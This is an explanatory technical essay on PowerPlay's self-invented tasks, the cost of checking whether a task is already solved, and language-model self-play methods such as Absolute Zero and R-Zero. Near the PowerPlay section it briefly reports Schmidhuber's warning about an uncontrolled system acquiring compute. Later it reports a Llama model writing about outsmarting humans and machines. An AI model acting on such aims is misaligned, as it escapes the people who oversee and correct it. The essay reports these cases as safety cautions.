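Without the line requiring the old solver to fail, a candidate program could output `T[1]` again with an exact copy of the present solver. The copy solves every task on the list, including `T[1]`, so the remaining conditions hold. This candidate needs very little code and no learning, and it doesn't need to retest old tasks because the solver hasn't changed. The search accepts the first pair of task and solver that passes, and hardly any pair could pass sooner. The next round could accept the same pair.

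Two simpler rules, even used together, would still let the loop run without making progress. PowerPlay could refuse any task already on its list, but a candidate could then offer `T[1]` with a time limit one step longer, then two steps longer, and so on. Each is formally a new task, and the present solver passes all of them. PowerPlay could also require the solver to change in some way, but a candidate could satisfy that rule by altering a part of the solver that none of the listed tasks uses.

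Requiring the old solver to fail the new task prevents the stall, because the new solver passes that task and so must differ from the old one in what it can do. The retention check extends this to all earlier solvers, so no solver appears twice. For example, solver `s[3]` failed task `T[4]`, and every solver from `s[4]` onwards passes it, so the search can never return to `s[3]`. A solver made of ten on-off switches has 1,024 possible settings, so PowerPlay could complete at most 1,023 rounds with it.

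A run of OOPS shows how many tasks the novelty check can rule out. Schmidhuber gave the system 30 versions of a simple symbol-writing task. Version $n$ required it to write $n$ ones followed by $n$ twos, and to do the same for all smaller numbers. After about 0.3 days it found a short program that solved the first six versions. The program worked for any $n$, and the system solved the other 24 versions in 20 milliseconds. It could already do those 24 before it had any record of solving them, so PowerPlay would have rejected them all, provided their time limits were long enough for the program to finish.

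PowerPlay also stops accepting trivial tasks when its solver can do them. For example, copying an input pattern to the output is an acceptable task at the start, when the solver can't do it. Once the solver has learned a general way of copying, all other copying tasks become unacceptable at the same time.

### Compression against novelty

PowerPlay puts two opposing pressures on its solver. Some tasks require an old skill to run faster or in a smaller solver, which encourages compression. A compressed solver tends to use the same code for several tasks, and shared code is more likely to work on untested tasks. The novelty check works against compression, because it accepts a completely new task only if the solver cannot already solve it, and learning such a task often makes the solver more complicated.

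Nobody sets the balance between compressing the solver and learning new skills in advance. The search accepts whichever success it finds first, so it compresses the solver when a simplification is quicker to find than a new skill. Compression also makes the next new task harder to find, because a solver that generalises better leaves fewer tasks unsolved.

The description-length bound can't guarantee that compression helps here, because PowerPlay's tasks aren't independent draws from a fixed source. The argument for compression relies on the looser principle that simple solutions tend to work on new tasks too.

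A second version of PowerPlay builds both pressures into a single cost. For a solver $s$ and a set of tasks, Schmidhuber gives this example:

$$\text{Cost}(s) = L(s) + \alpha \sum_{T} \big[t_s(T) - r(T)\big]$$

Here $L(s)$ is the solver's length in bits, $t_s(T)$ is the time it takes on task $T$, $r(T)$ is the reward for solving the task, and $\alpha$ sets the weight of time relative to length. If a solver fails a task, PowerPlay counts the maximum time for it. PowerPlay accepts a change only if it lowers the total cost over all tasks so far, including the new one, by more than a fixed positive amount.

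This version doesn't need a separate novelty check, because an already solved task paired with an unchanged solver doesn't produce the required saving. The retention check is weaker, though, because the new solver may lose an old skill if it gains enough elsewhere. Another variant accepts a change if the probability of forgetting any old skill is below a threshold.

Schmidhuber compares PowerPlay with a construction in mathematical logic. In 1931 Kurt Gödel showed that any sufficiently powerful and consistent system of axioms leaves some true statement unprovable. Mathematicians can add that statement as a new axiom, which gives a stronger system that still proves all the old theorems. The stronger system has its own unprovable statement, so the process can continue. PowerPlay's solver corresponds to a theorem prover, its solved tasks to theorems, and each newly accepted task to a previously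 unprovable statement.

The Gödel analogy explains the novelty check well but fits the rest of the framework less closely. PowerPlay also needs a retention check, because changing a network's weights can easily destroy an old skill, whereas adding an axiom never removes an old theorem. A task may also be out of reach only because of its time limit. Finally, Gödel's method constructs the unprovable statement from the axioms, while PowerPlay usually has to find tasks its solver fails by trying them.

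### First experiment: labelling points in a square

Srivastava and colleagues tested PowerPlay on two small networks in 2012. Their first experiment, with the labelled square, comes closest to Gödel's construction because it creates each new task by reversing the label that the solver outputs for a point, so every point supplies exactly one unsolved task.

The candidates were bit strings. If a string began with 0, the task was to simplify the network by shrinking its weights. Otherwise the string picked out a point in the square, and training adjusted the weights until the network gave the new label there and still labelled all earlier points correctly. The search tried the strings from short to long with steadily increasing time limits, and spent roughly half its time on simplification.

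The random starting weights gave the network an arbitrary, possibly curved boundary between the two labels, which simplification soon straightened. For the first few tasks, the search found points whose new labels a straight boundary could fit. Such points became harder to find as the list of tasks grew, and the boundary began to curve and then became increasingly irregular. The researchers call the switch from straight to curved boundaries a new developmental stage. They explain that the search uses simple tasks first because they are easier to invent and check.

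They also write that the solver becomes "increasingly more powerful", which forces the system to invent harder tasks. This is true only in a limited sense. The list of points whose labels the network had to maintain grew, but every network solves exactly half of the possible tasks in the square. Unsolved tasks never became scarce, since every point still supplied one. The difficulty was learning a new label without losing any of the old ones.

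The labels don't correspond to any fact outside the experiment, so nobody can say whether the network got better at labelling points. Suppose instead that the right-half rule from the ten-point example gives the correct labels, and the network already follows it everywhere. Every admissible task then requires a wrong label, and PowerPlay can continue only by making the network less accurate. If the network is right about 98% of the square, a point chosen uniformly at random gives a correct target only 2% of the time. In this design, the better a solver already is by some outside standard, the more its self-made tasks will damage it.

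This problem comes from letting the search choose the required answer. If a task's goal test checks something real, such as whether a robot arm has reached its target, a failure by the present solver is a real shortcoming. The experiment shows that the loop keeps running and that the two pressures visibly shape the solver, but it provides no evidence of useful generalisation.

### Second experiment: moving a window over a photograph

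The second experiment used a recurrent network, in which activity feeds back from step to step, so that earlier inputs can affect later actions. Schmidhuber (2012), in *Self-Delimiting Neural Networks*, had designed this type of network partly with PowerPlay in mind. It has a "halt" neuron that ends the computation. Most of the other neurons belong to groups in which at most one neuron can be active at a time, so a typical task uses only some of the connections. The system records which tasks use each connection, so after a change it has to retest only the tasks that use the changed connections.

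The network moved a window of 81 by 81 pixels over a photograph of the city of Lugano. It received 25 brightness readings from the window, with finer detail at the centre than at the edges. Its eight outputs set the direction of each movement and the distance, from 1 to 81 pixels.

A task began with a set of numbers that stayed fixed throughout the attempt and identified the task. To solve it, the network had to halt with a particular pattern of activity in three internal neurons. For each new set of numbers, the search went through these steps:

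1. It ran the present network for a randomly chosen share of the time budget, between zero and one half. If the network halted, the search treated the task as already solved and rejected it.
2. It changed between one and fifteen randomly chosen weights and ran the modified network.
3. If the modified network halted, its final internal pattern became the goal of the task.
4. It accepted the change if the network also still reproduced the stored patterns for all earlier tasks.

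Compression tasks required the network either to make its weights smaller without using its connections more often in total, or to use its connections less often without making its weights larger.

In the run the researchers describe in detail, the network learned 340 tasks. Of these, 67 were new action sequences, found within eight hours on a standard PC, or about one every seven minutes. The other 273 were compressions. Over time, earlier skills tended to need fewer connections and fewer interactions with the photograph. Some skills came to need more, but reductions in dozens of others made up for this. The researchers report similar results from other runs.

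On average, a new skill changed only 2.9 of the network's 1,120 connections, although a typical task used about 600. Srivastava and colleagues take this as a sign that the network was reusing a lot of earlier knowledge. Part of the result was guaranteed, because the search never changed more than fifteen weights at a time, so at least 585 of those 600 connections would have stayed the same regardless. Comparing the accepted changes with the proposed ones is more informative. If the search chose evenly between one and fifteen, the average proposal altered eight weights, compared with 2.9 for the average accepted change.

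The researchers attribute this to PowerPlay's preference for tasks that it can check quickly, since a smaller change usually affects fewer old tasks. But a smaller change is also less likely to break an old skill and fail the retention check. The average of 2.9 fits both explanations, so it doesn't show how much each contributed.

The preference for quick checks can also reduce code sharing. As the run went on, different tasks used increasingly separate sets of connections. This made it easier to change one skill without retesting the others, but a skill with its own connections does less to help with new tasks. After 227 tasks, every skill still used the same 110 connections, most of them leading from the inputs.

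The novelty check in this experiment was also fairly loose. If the randomly chosen share of the time budget was close to zero, the old network had almost no time to halt, and the task counted as unsolved even if the network would have halted a moment later. Some of the 67 skills may therefore have been things the old network could do slightly more slowly. In another respect the check was strict, since a task was disqualified if the old network halted in any internal state. A more thorough check would have taken longer, and the time such checks take is a problem for every system of this kind.

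The goals in this experiment were as arbitrary as the labels in the first one. The network first produced a new behaviour, and whatever internal pattern resulted became the goal. Nobody had a use for the 67 action sequences, and the researchers concede that people may find the changes in the network's weights hard to interpret. They compare the network to a playing baby whose parents can't see what it is learning.

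### Whether self-made tasks help with other people's

Neither experiment included tasks supplied by a user. Srivastava and colleagues hypothesised that a system that had run PowerPlay for a while would learn many such tasks faster, but they left testing this for future work. Faster learning of users' tasks is the main practical reason for building such a system, so the missing test is a serious gap.

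Schmidhuber proposes two ways of using PowerPlay for outside tasks. Users can occasionally insert their own tasks into the sequence, which also steers the later self-made ones, or they can copy the trained solver and adapt the copy to a single outside task, without requiring it to remember anything else. He doesn't claim that either will always help. Someone could design outside tasks for which learning the self-made ones is no use, and the earlier learning "may turn out to slow down the search". He asks for research into when it helps.

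Schmidhuber's earlier work with OOPS shows that one task can help greatly with another. The system had spent a week failing to solve the Towers of Hanoi puzzle with more than three disks. The puzzle is to move a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without ever placing a larger disk on a smaller one. When Schmidhuber trained the system on the symbol-writing task first, it found a general solution to the puzzle and solved it for up to 30 disks, which takes more than a billion moves. The whole run lasted four days. The new program began by making the instructions from the earlier solution more probable, which made the search roughly 1,000 times faster. However, Schmidhuber had picked the easier task himself, knowing that both tasks have recursive solutions, in which a procedure calls itself on a smaller version of the problem. PowerPlay would have to come across such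 a task without any information about what it would be useful for.

Cropper (2019) tested self-made practice more directly with a different system, Playgol. It first draws tasks at random, tries to solve them and saves every program that works. It then attempts the user's tasks and can use the saved programs as building blocks. In one test, a robot had to move itself and a ball around a five-by-five grid. Without practice, the system solved 12% of 1,000 test tasks. It solved more with every amount of practice Cropper tried, from 200 to 2,000 tasks. These were a small fraction of the possible tasks, so the improvement didn't come simply from practising the test tasks in advance. However, the practice and test tasks came from the same source, which isn't guaranteed when PowerPlay chooses its own tasks.

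Cropper also derives a condition for practice to help, which partly answers Schmidhuber's request. Suppose a learner starts with $p$ building blocks and needs a program of $n$ lines. Practice adds $c$ blocks and shortens the program by $k$ lines. The learner then needs fewer examples, according to the theory, if

$$n \ln p > (n-k)\ln(p+c)$$

The robot has six basic actions, so if practice shortens a program from five lines to three, this condition holds as long as practice adds no more than 13 blocks. If it adds 14 or more, the larger choice of blocks outweighs the benefit of the shorter program. Useless skills therefore slow down later searches, which have to consider them too.

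Playgol has no novelty check, but it doesn't stall. It practises on a fixed-size random batch of tasks and then stops, so it cannot keep picking the easiest one. The stalling argument applies to searches like PowerPlay, which take the first acceptable pair they find, not to all self-set practice. Playgol can still waste some effort on a task it can already solve, since it may save a program that does nothing new.

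### Greedy search and trivial novelty

PowerPlay is greedy, meaning it always takes the available step that needs the least computation and doesn't plan ahead. Schmidhuber acknowledges that a long series of easy tasks could keep it from learning hard ones, at least for a time. He expects general-purpose solvers to run out of easy tasks soon, because their capacity is limited and each new skill tends to solve many untried tasks too.

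The capacity limit guarantees an eventual end, since no solver can appear twice, but this guarantee is very weak for networks of realistic size. If each of the 1,120 weights in the second experiment takes 32 bits, there are up to $2^{35{,}840}$ possible networks. "Soon" therefore depends on how quickly generalisation uses up the easy tasks, which the experiments didn't measure. In the square, it didn't use them up, because every point continued to provide one.

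Schmidhuber describes a version of PowerPlay that produces new tasks indefinitely with almost no generalisation. Each task is a number that calls its own new piece of code, and the goal is any output that no earlier task has produced. Old code never changes, so the retention check is trivial, and any new output automatically counts as novel. New code may call old code, but existing code alone never solves a new task. Like a lookup table, this solver can pass every check and still fail every task that isn't on its list, so the novelty check keeps the solver changing without ensuring that the changes are useful.

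He replies that a solver with limited storage must eventually start to compress, and that most will start much sooner, because a task that reuses old code is often easier to find than one that needs new code. The second experiment offers some support, since most of its accepted tasks were compressions. But the researchers had given compression half of the search time, so the result doesn't show how much a solver would compress without that help.

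He also answers two objections to the basic version of PowerPlay. First, it discards its failed attempts, which a more ambitious learner could use to improve its understanding of the world. He suggests storing the whole history and letting the system set itself the task of compressing it. Second, it only accepts or rejects each change, regardless of how much progress the change makes. The cost-based version addresses this by measuring savings in time and length.

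Schmidhuber ends by warning about very general versions of PowerPlay, which could write almost any program and set themselves almost any task. He advises against running one in an uncontrolled setting, such as a network of internet-connected computers with access to physical devices and a way to acquire more computing resources. It would keep changing in ways that are hard to predict, and its only aim would be to solve more problems, which could conflict with what people want. It could also damage itself by trying something harmful.

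*One Big Net For Everything* (Schmidhuber, 2018), a later proposal without experiments, uses tasks that users supply. A copy of the network learns each new task and may forget old ones. The main network then trains on recordings of the new skill and of earlier skills that are still useful. This replaces the strict retention check, and Schmidhuber doesn't expect any single round of retraining to preserve everything perfectly. The system also tries to learn each task with an untrained network, giving it as much time as the experienced one, so if earlier learning hinders the search, it takes at most about twice as long as starting from scratch.

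## What it costs to show that a task is not already solved

It is harder to show that a solver can't solve a task than that it can, because one success proves that it can, while a solver that has failed so far might succeed with another second of running time or another attempt. The computation a novelty check needs therefore depends on how long the solver runs, and how many attempts it gets, before the task counts as unsolved.

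### Why a task needs a time limit

Suppose the task is to output the number 7, with no time limit. A solver that outputs 7 after a million steps has solved the task, but one that is still running at that point might output 7 at the next step or never.

No program can determine, for every possible solver, whether it already solves a given task. If a checker could read any solver's code and correctly report whether the solver will ever output 7, someone could write a solver that runs the checker on its own code. This solver would loop forever if the checker reported that it will output 7, and output 7 if the checker reported that it won't. Either report would be wrong, so no such checker can exist. This is a version of the halting problem, the question of whether a given program will ever stop. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that the halting problem is undecidable, meaning that no program can answer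 it correctly in every case. Henry Rice later extended the result to every property of what programs compute, except those that all programs share or all lack. The result therefore applies to whether a program solves a task, as long as some programs solve it and others don't.

These theorems rule out a checker that works for all programs, but particular solvers can be easy to check. For example, the small network that labels points in a square always finishes after a fixed number of operations, so one run is enough to check it.

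A time limit makes the question decidable for any solver. The search runs the solver until it succeeds, stops or reaches the limit, so a limit of 1,000 steps means at most 1,000 steps of checking. However, "unsolved" then means unsolved within that limit. In *Learning to Optimize through Solver-Grounded Self-Play*, Jiang, Wu and colleagues (2026) train a language model to write programs for optimisation problems, such as finding the cheapest production plan. They stop each program after 60 seconds, so a correct program that needs 61 seconds counts as a failure.

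A search can save time by ending the novelty check before the task's time limit, but it will then sometimes call a solved task unsolved. In PowerPlay's recurrent-network experiment, Srivastava and colleagues gave the check a random share of the time budget, up to half. If all shares in that range were equally likely, the check got a quarter of the budget on average. With a budget of 1,024 steps and an old network that would halt after 200, the check would then stop too early 39% of the time, and the search would use the rest of its budget on a skill the network already has.

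### How many failures are enough

Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so a time limit doesn't settle whether they can solve a task. If a model's pass rate on a task is $p$ and its attempts are independent, the probability that it fails $k$ times in a row is

$$(1-p)^k$$

A model with a pass rate of 10% fails eight times in a row with probability $0.9^8$, or 0.43. Eight failures are therefore weak evidence that it can't do the task.

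To find out which pass rates the failures do exclude, set this probability equal to 5% and solve for $p$:

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/k}$$

For eight failures this gives 31%. If the pass rate were any higher, eight failures in a row would happen less than 5% of the time, so 31% is the upper limit at 95% confidence. Solving for $k$ instead gives the number of failures needed to exclude a chosen pass rate. For 3%, it is $\ln 0.05 / \ln 0.97 = 98.4$, so the search needs 99 failures in a row.

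| Pass rate to exclude | Failures in a row needed |
|---|---|
| 50% | 5 |
| 10% | 29 |
| 3% | 99 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

The number of failures needed to exclude a low pass rate is roughly 3 divided by that rate. No number of failures excludes every pass rate above zero. If each attempt can run for 60 seconds, 99 failures could take 99 minutes of computing time, compared with 8 minutes for 8 failures.

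The designer therefore has to decide what pass rate counts as solved. One success shows only that the pass rate is above zero, and a model that guesses on a yes-or-no task succeeds half the time. If the threshold is a pass rate of at least 50%, the system needs just five failures to call a task unsolved.

Another approach starts from an assumption about which pass rates are likely. Nomand, Voss and colleagues (2026), in *Early Verdicts, Better Budgets*, use it to decide when to give up on a task. If all pass rates are equally likely beforehand, then after $n$ failures the chance of at least one success by attempt $k$ is

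$$\frac{k-n}{k+1}$$

After eight failures, another eight attempts would still have an 8/17 (47%) chance of producing at least one success. That chance would be lower if the proposer mostly generated very hard tasks, because high pass rates would be less likely from the start.

A search that tries many tasks will also collect some that the solver can do but failed by bad luck. Suppose the solver has a 30% pass rate on 900 of 1,000 proposed tasks and can't do the other 100 at all. If the search accepted every task that the solver failed eight times out of eight, it would accept all 100 of the impossible tasks and about 52 of the others. About a third of the accepted tasks would then be ones the solver can already do 30% of the time.

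Randomness can also bring back the stalling that the novelty check is meant to prevent. Suppose the new solver is an exact copy of the old one, with a pass rate of 10% on the proposed task, and each gets eight attempts. The old solver fails all eight with probability 0.43, and the copy succeeds at least once with probability 0.57, so the search accepts the unchanged solver about a quarter of the time. If the new solver has to pass at least four of its eight attempts, the acceptance rate falls to about 0.2%. Schmidhuber allows for versions of PowerPlay that use repeated trials, but assumes that a fixed, limited number is enough to estimate how well each solver does.

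### Trials, proofs and constructed tasks

Running the solver is the most widely applicable check, since it needs only a working solver and a way to judge the result. Jiang and colleagues have their model invent problems and attempt each one several times. Problems of medium difficulty then guide what it invents next.

Schmidhuber describes proof search as the most general method. The system stores axioms that describe how each instruction changes the solver's state, then searches systematically for a proof that the new solver can do all the tasks and the old one can't. A proof can take much less computation than a trial. For example, if a solver outputs only even numbers, a short proof shows that it will never output 7 or any other odd number, whatever the time limit.

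If a deterministic solver with a time limit fails a task, a step-by-step record of the run proves the failure. Finding a shorter proof may take far longer than running the solver, and a network with thousands of weights rarely has a simple property, such as "all outputs are even", that would allow one. Both of the first PowerPlay experiments ran the network instead of searching for a proof.

In the labelled-square experiment, the search requires the opposite of the network's current label, so it needs one run per unsolved task. Picking the required labels at random would take two runs on average. The halting-problem argument uses the same trick, since its solver does the opposite of whatever the checker reports.

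Constructing a task in this way works only if the designer can choose the required answer, and in a task like adding two numbers the answer is fixed. The solver must also always give the same answer. If a task requires "no" and a language model answers "yes" on 60% of its attempts and "no" on the rest, the model already solves the task 40% of the time.

### Retesting old skills

Schmidhuber expects the retention check to often take much more time than the novelty check, because a simple version reruns every earlier task. With 99 tasks on the list, the next accepted change needs 99 retests, and growing the list to 100 tasks takes 4,950 in total. Rejected changes add more retests, although the search can stop retesting a change as soon as it finds a lost skill.

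PowerPlay reduces this work by recording which tasks use each connection. The search can then skip every task that uses none of the altered connections, because a deterministic run that never uses an altered connection goes exactly as before. After accepting a change, the system updates the record, because some solutions may now use different connections.

Srivastava and colleagues argue that retesting only the tasks that use a changed connection avoids a slowdown in proportion to the number of tasks, but their figures suggest that the saving depends heavily on which connections change. A typical task used about 600 of the 1,120 connections. If a change altered three connections at random, which is about the average number, a task would have only about a 10% chance of using none of them, so the search would still have to retest about nine tasks out of ten. The search would retest fewer tasks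 if few of them used the altered connections, but it would have to retest every task if the change altered any of the 110 connections that every skill used. Most language models use nearly all their weights for every word, so tracking which weights each task uses would avoid almost no retesting.

Another option is to freeze the old parts of the solver and only add new ones. In a version of PowerPlay based on the earlier program-search system OOPS, half of the search time goes to running the old solver on the new task, and new code is added only if the running program requests it. The old code doesn't change, so the earlier tasks stay solved. This run can also serve as the novelty check, because if the old solver finishes the task without requesting new code, the task was already solvable. The other half of the time goes to trying a separate new program, which may call the old code but must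 solve all the old tasks as well as the new one.

When a solver's answers vary, a retention check can also reject harmless changes. Suppose an unchanged solver has a pass rate of 99% on each of 100 old tasks. If it attempts each task once, it fails at least one 63% of the time. Allowing a second attempt after a failure reduces this to about 1%, but makes real damage harder to detect. A solver whose pass rate on a task has dropped from 99% to 50% would still pass that task three times out of four.

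### Predicting the pass rate before running the solver

Researchers who train language models have a similar problem with tasks that their model already solves. In GRPO, a common training method, the model makes a group of attempts at each task, and training makes the attempts that scored above the group's average more likely. If every attempt gets the same mark, there is nothing to learn from the comparison. Sha, Zhai and Zhao (2026), in *ThinkPrior*, give the probability of this for $G$ attempts:

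$$p^G + (1-p)^G$$

The chance that eight attempts all pass or all fail is 66% for a task with a pass rate of 5% or 95%, and less than 1% for a task with a pass rate of 50%. Training therefore benefits from skipping tasks the model nearly always solves or nearly always fails, whereas a novelty check removes only the solved ones.

The potential time savings are large. *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (Gholipour, Assuncao and colleagues, 2026) cites measurements in which generating attempts took about 70% to over 90% of a training step's time. In the paper's own tests, which used shorter answers, generation took 49–58%.

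The simplest filter, dynamic sampling, makes all the attempts first and then discards each group whose attempts all got the same mark. It doesn't depend on predictions, but it wastes the discarded attempts. Predicting each task's pass rate from earlier attempts requires fewer new ones. Qu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Can Prompt Difficulty be Online Predicted for Accelerating RL Finetuning*, updated these predictions after every group of attempts and matched dynamic sampling with 21% as many attempts.

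Predictions based on past results go out of date as the model learns, because a task it failed earlier may have become easy. To address this, *Train at the Moving Edge* (Wu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) introduces HIVE, a method that first uses past results to choose candidate tasks. The current model then reads each candidate, and HIVE keeps the half whose text the model is most uncertain about. Reading takes far less time than answering, adding 0.82 seconds to a training step in which generating attempts took 147 seconds.

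They compared several methods on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model with 7 billion weights:

| Method | Basis for choosing tasks | Attempts | Training time | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dynamic sampling | Full group of attempts | 13.1 million | 198 hours | 57.8% |
| GRESO | Past results | 6.3 million | 112 hours | 58.6% |
| PCL | A separate predictor | 6.3 million | 114 hours | 52.0% |
| HIVE | Past results and current uncertainty | 3.9 million | 86 hours | 59.7% |

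HIVE used 70% fewer attempts than dynamic sampling and less than half the training time. Its higher score is less convincing, because nearly all of the difference comes from one of the six tests. PCL saved as many attempts as GRESO but scored almost six points below dynamic sampling, so using fewer attempts doesn't by itself show that a predictor is choosing good tasks.

A newly invented task has no past results to base an estimate on. Sha and colleagues get their first estimates by having a smaller model attempt each task 16 times. Combined with dynamic sampling, this method reduced the larger model's attempts by 10.6%, with the same average score on a mathematics test. It saved about 875 attempts per training run but needed 4,000 attempts by the smaller model beforehand. The smaller model's attempts take less compute, and several runs can share them, but if a search invents a task and uses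 it only once, no other run can share the attempts at it.

The smaller model's solve rate was also often a poor guide to the larger model's. Of 76 tasks that the larger model solved between roughly 18% and 82% of the time, the smaller model solved 21 either always or never. These tasks started near the bottom of the ranking, although training reached some of them later.

Other predictors work from the task's text or the solver's reaction to it:

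- *Text:* *Difficulty-Estimated Policy Optimization* (2026) trains a small language network alongside the main model to predict its pass rates, so the estimates can follow the model as it changes.
- *Perplexity:* This measures how poorly a model predicts a piece of text. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models with Intrinsic Exploration* (2025) found that models tend to have higher pass rates on tasks whose wording has lower perplexity.
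- *Internal activity:* *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026) predicts whether a model's code will pass its tests from the model's internal state just before it starts writing. Given one task that the model passes and one that it fails, the predictor ranks them correctly about 88% of the time, compared with 66% for the length of the task's text alone.

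Predictions from a model's internal activity can become less accurate when the model reasons for longer before answering. In *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026), a simple predictor for the openly available model GPT-OSS-20B at high reasoning effort scored only 0.64 on the same kind of ranking measure, where 0.5 is chance. A more flexible predictor reached 0.76 but estimated the pass rate itself less accurately than the simple one. This limitation is serious because long attempts are the ones most worth avoiding.

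Skipping solved tasks doesn't always improve the trained model. *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?* (2026) compared five settings and found that filtering by predicted success helped in the two where predicted success averaged below one half. In the other three, it mainly removed tasks that the model always solved, and brought no gain. The researchers then gave harder tasks to one of the models that hadn't benefited, and its accuracy rose by less than two percentage points. A later setting where predicted success also averaged below one half showed no significant gain.

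These predictions help a novelty check less than they help training, because the check can stop at the first success. Rejecting a task with a pass rate of 95% takes about 1.05 attempts on average, so a prediction would save little. Most of the attempts go to tasks that the solver can't do, since each needs 99 failures to exclude a pass rate of 3%. To replace those attempts, a predictor would have to tell a pass rate of 3% from zero. The smaller model in Sha and colleagues' experiment couldn't reliably tell even pass rates above 18% from zero.

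## Language models that invent their own training tasks

Researchers who train language models on tasks the models invent have largely replaced strict novelty checks with a difficulty check. The solver attempts each new task a few times, and the system favours tasks that the solver completes on some attempts but not others.

Most of these systems repeat the same round:

1. The proposer, a language model, writes a task.
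2. A program discards the task if it is malformed or has no usable answer.
3. The solver attempts the task several times, often eight or ten.
4. A verifier marks each attempt right or wrong, which gives an estimate of the pass rate.
5. Training makes the solver's successful answers more likely. It also makes the proposer more likely to write tasks like those that earned the highest rewards, and a task's reward usually depends on its pass rate.

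The proposer and solver can be separate models, or one model with two sets of instructions.

### Why a task needs both successes and failures

Many of these systems use GRPO, which makes an attempt more likely in future if it scores above the average for its task, and less likely if it scores below. Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, give the adjustment for attempt $i$ as

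$$\hat A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

where $r_i$ is that attempt's reward, and the mean and standard deviation cover all attempts at the task. If two of eight attempts succeed, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each success gets +1.73 and each failure gets −0.58.

When a fraction $p$ of the attempts succeed, the average size of the adjustments is $2\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. This is 1 when half succeed, 0.66 when one in eight does, and 0 when all succeed or all fail. A task with no successes may be what the solver most needs to learn, but it can't learn what to do differently from eight identical failures.

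Machine learning systems were choosing tasks of suitable difficulty before language models did. In asymmetric self-play, which Sainbayar Sukhbaatar and colleagues introduced in 2018, a learner called Alice does something in a simulated world and a second learner, Bob, has to repeat or undo it. Alice's reward grows with the extra time Bob takes, which favours tasks quick for Alice but slow for Bob. POET, a 2019 system, invents obstacle courses for simulated walking robots. It admits a new course only if a robot's score falls between a lower and an upper limit, which rules out courses that are too hard or too easy.

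### Absolute Zero

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, trained a language model on programming puzzles that it wrote itself. The only example they supplied was a program that returns its input unchanged. Each puzzle starts from a program, an input and the resulting output, and hides one of them:

- **Deduction:** predict the output from the program and the input.
- **Abduction:** find an input that makes the program produce a given output.
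- **Induction:** write a program from a short description and half of the input–output examples. The answer must also work on the other half, which discourages programs that just list the examples.

The proposer doesn't need to know the answers, because Python runs each proposed program and records the output. The system rejects programs that crash, use certain risky packages, or give different outputs on two runs. It then estimates the solver's pass rate, $\bar r$, and gives the proposer this reward:

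$$r_{\text{propose}} = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } \bar r = 0 \text{ or } \bar r = 1\\ 1-\bar r & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Zhao and colleagues describe this as rewarding moderate difficulty most, but the formula actually gives the highest reward to the lowest pass rate above zero. With eight attempts, a single success earns the proposer 0.875 and four successes earn 0.5. Chance moderates this, because a very hard task will often get no successes and earn nothing. If a task's true pass rate is $p$ and the solver makes $n$ attempts, the expected reward is

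$$(1-p) - (1-p)^n$$

If the solver makes eight attempts at each task, the proposer's average reward is highest for tasks that the solver gets right about 26% of the time.

The researchers measured the results on three coding tests and six mathematics tests, none of which supplied training tasks:

| Model | Coding | Mathematics | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Coder, before training | 56.6% | 23.9% | 40.2% |
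| The same model after Absolute Zero | 61.6% | 39.1% | 50.4% |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero, which used 57,000 curated mathematics examples | 55.6% | 41.6% | 48.6% |

Absolute Zero gained 15 points in mathematics even though all its training tasks were about code. Models that other researchers had trained on curated coding problems gained only 0.65 points in mathematics on average. Absolute Zero's lead in the table depends on the choice of starting model. Open-Reasoner-Zero began from the ordinary Qwen2.5-7B model, not the coding version. From that same ordinary model, Absolute Zero reached 46.8%, below Open-Reasoner-Zero's 48.6%.

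Most of the gain came from training the solver. When Zhao and colleagues trained only the solver, and the same model wrote tasks without being rewarded for them, the average score was 45.4%, compared with 46.8% when they also trained the proposer. The model scored 39.8% before training, so training the solver alone produced 5.6 of the 7 percentage points gained.

Absolute Zero also doesn't use GRPO. It compares the reward for each attempt with the average reward for all puzzles of the same type, so a puzzle that the solver always gets right can still change the solver. The zero reward discourages the proposer from writing such puzzles, but the system stores and uses every valid puzzle regardless of its reward.

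The researchers also trained a Llama model, which occasionally wrote worrying passages in its reasoning, including one about outsmarting humans and other machines. They conclude that such systems still need human oversight.

### R-Zero

Python can't check the answer to a mathematics question written in ordinary language. Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *R-Zero*, use the solver's own majority vote instead. They start with two copies of one model, a Challenger that writes questions and a Solver that answers each of them ten times. The most common answer becomes the official one. If $\hat p$ is the share of answers that match it, the Challenger's reward is

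$$r_{\text{uncertainty}} = 1 - 2\left|\hat p - \tfrac12\right|$$

This differs from Absolute Zero's reward in both its shape and what it measures:

| Share of attempts that match the official answer | Absolute Zero | R-Zero |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | can't occur |
| 10% | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| 30% | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| 50% | 0.5 | 1 |
| 90% | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| 100% | 0 | 0 |

In R-Zero, the share of answers that match the most common one can't be zero, because the most common answer always matches itself. R-Zero therefore can't detect when the Solver never gets a question right. If six answers out of ten contain the same mistake, the question looks like one with a pass rate of 60%.

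In each round, the system trains the Challenger while the Solver stays fixed, then has the Challenger write 8,000 questions. It keeps those on which three to seven of the Solver's ten answers agree, and trains the Solver to give the majority answer.

According to the project page for *R-Zero*, Qwen3-4B-Base averaged 42.6% on seven mathematics tests before training. It averaged 44.4% after training on questions from an untrained Challenger, and 48.1%, 48.4% and 49.1% after one, two and three rounds of the full method. Most of the improvement came in the first round. The model's average on general reasoning tests also rose, from 26.3% to 31.2%, although all the training questions were about mathematics.

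A fourth round reduced the mathematics score to 46.5%. Smaller models peaked earlier, and the smallest, with 0.6 billion weights, did best after a single round. Huang and colleagues checked 200 questions from each of the first three rounds against answers from GPT-4o, which they treated as always correct. The questions got harder. The Solver from the first round scored 59% on that round's questions and 47% on the third round's. But the share of official answers that were right fell from 79% to 69% and then 63%, so by the third round more than a third of the questions were training the Solver to give a wrong answer.

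### How these systems differ from PowerPlay

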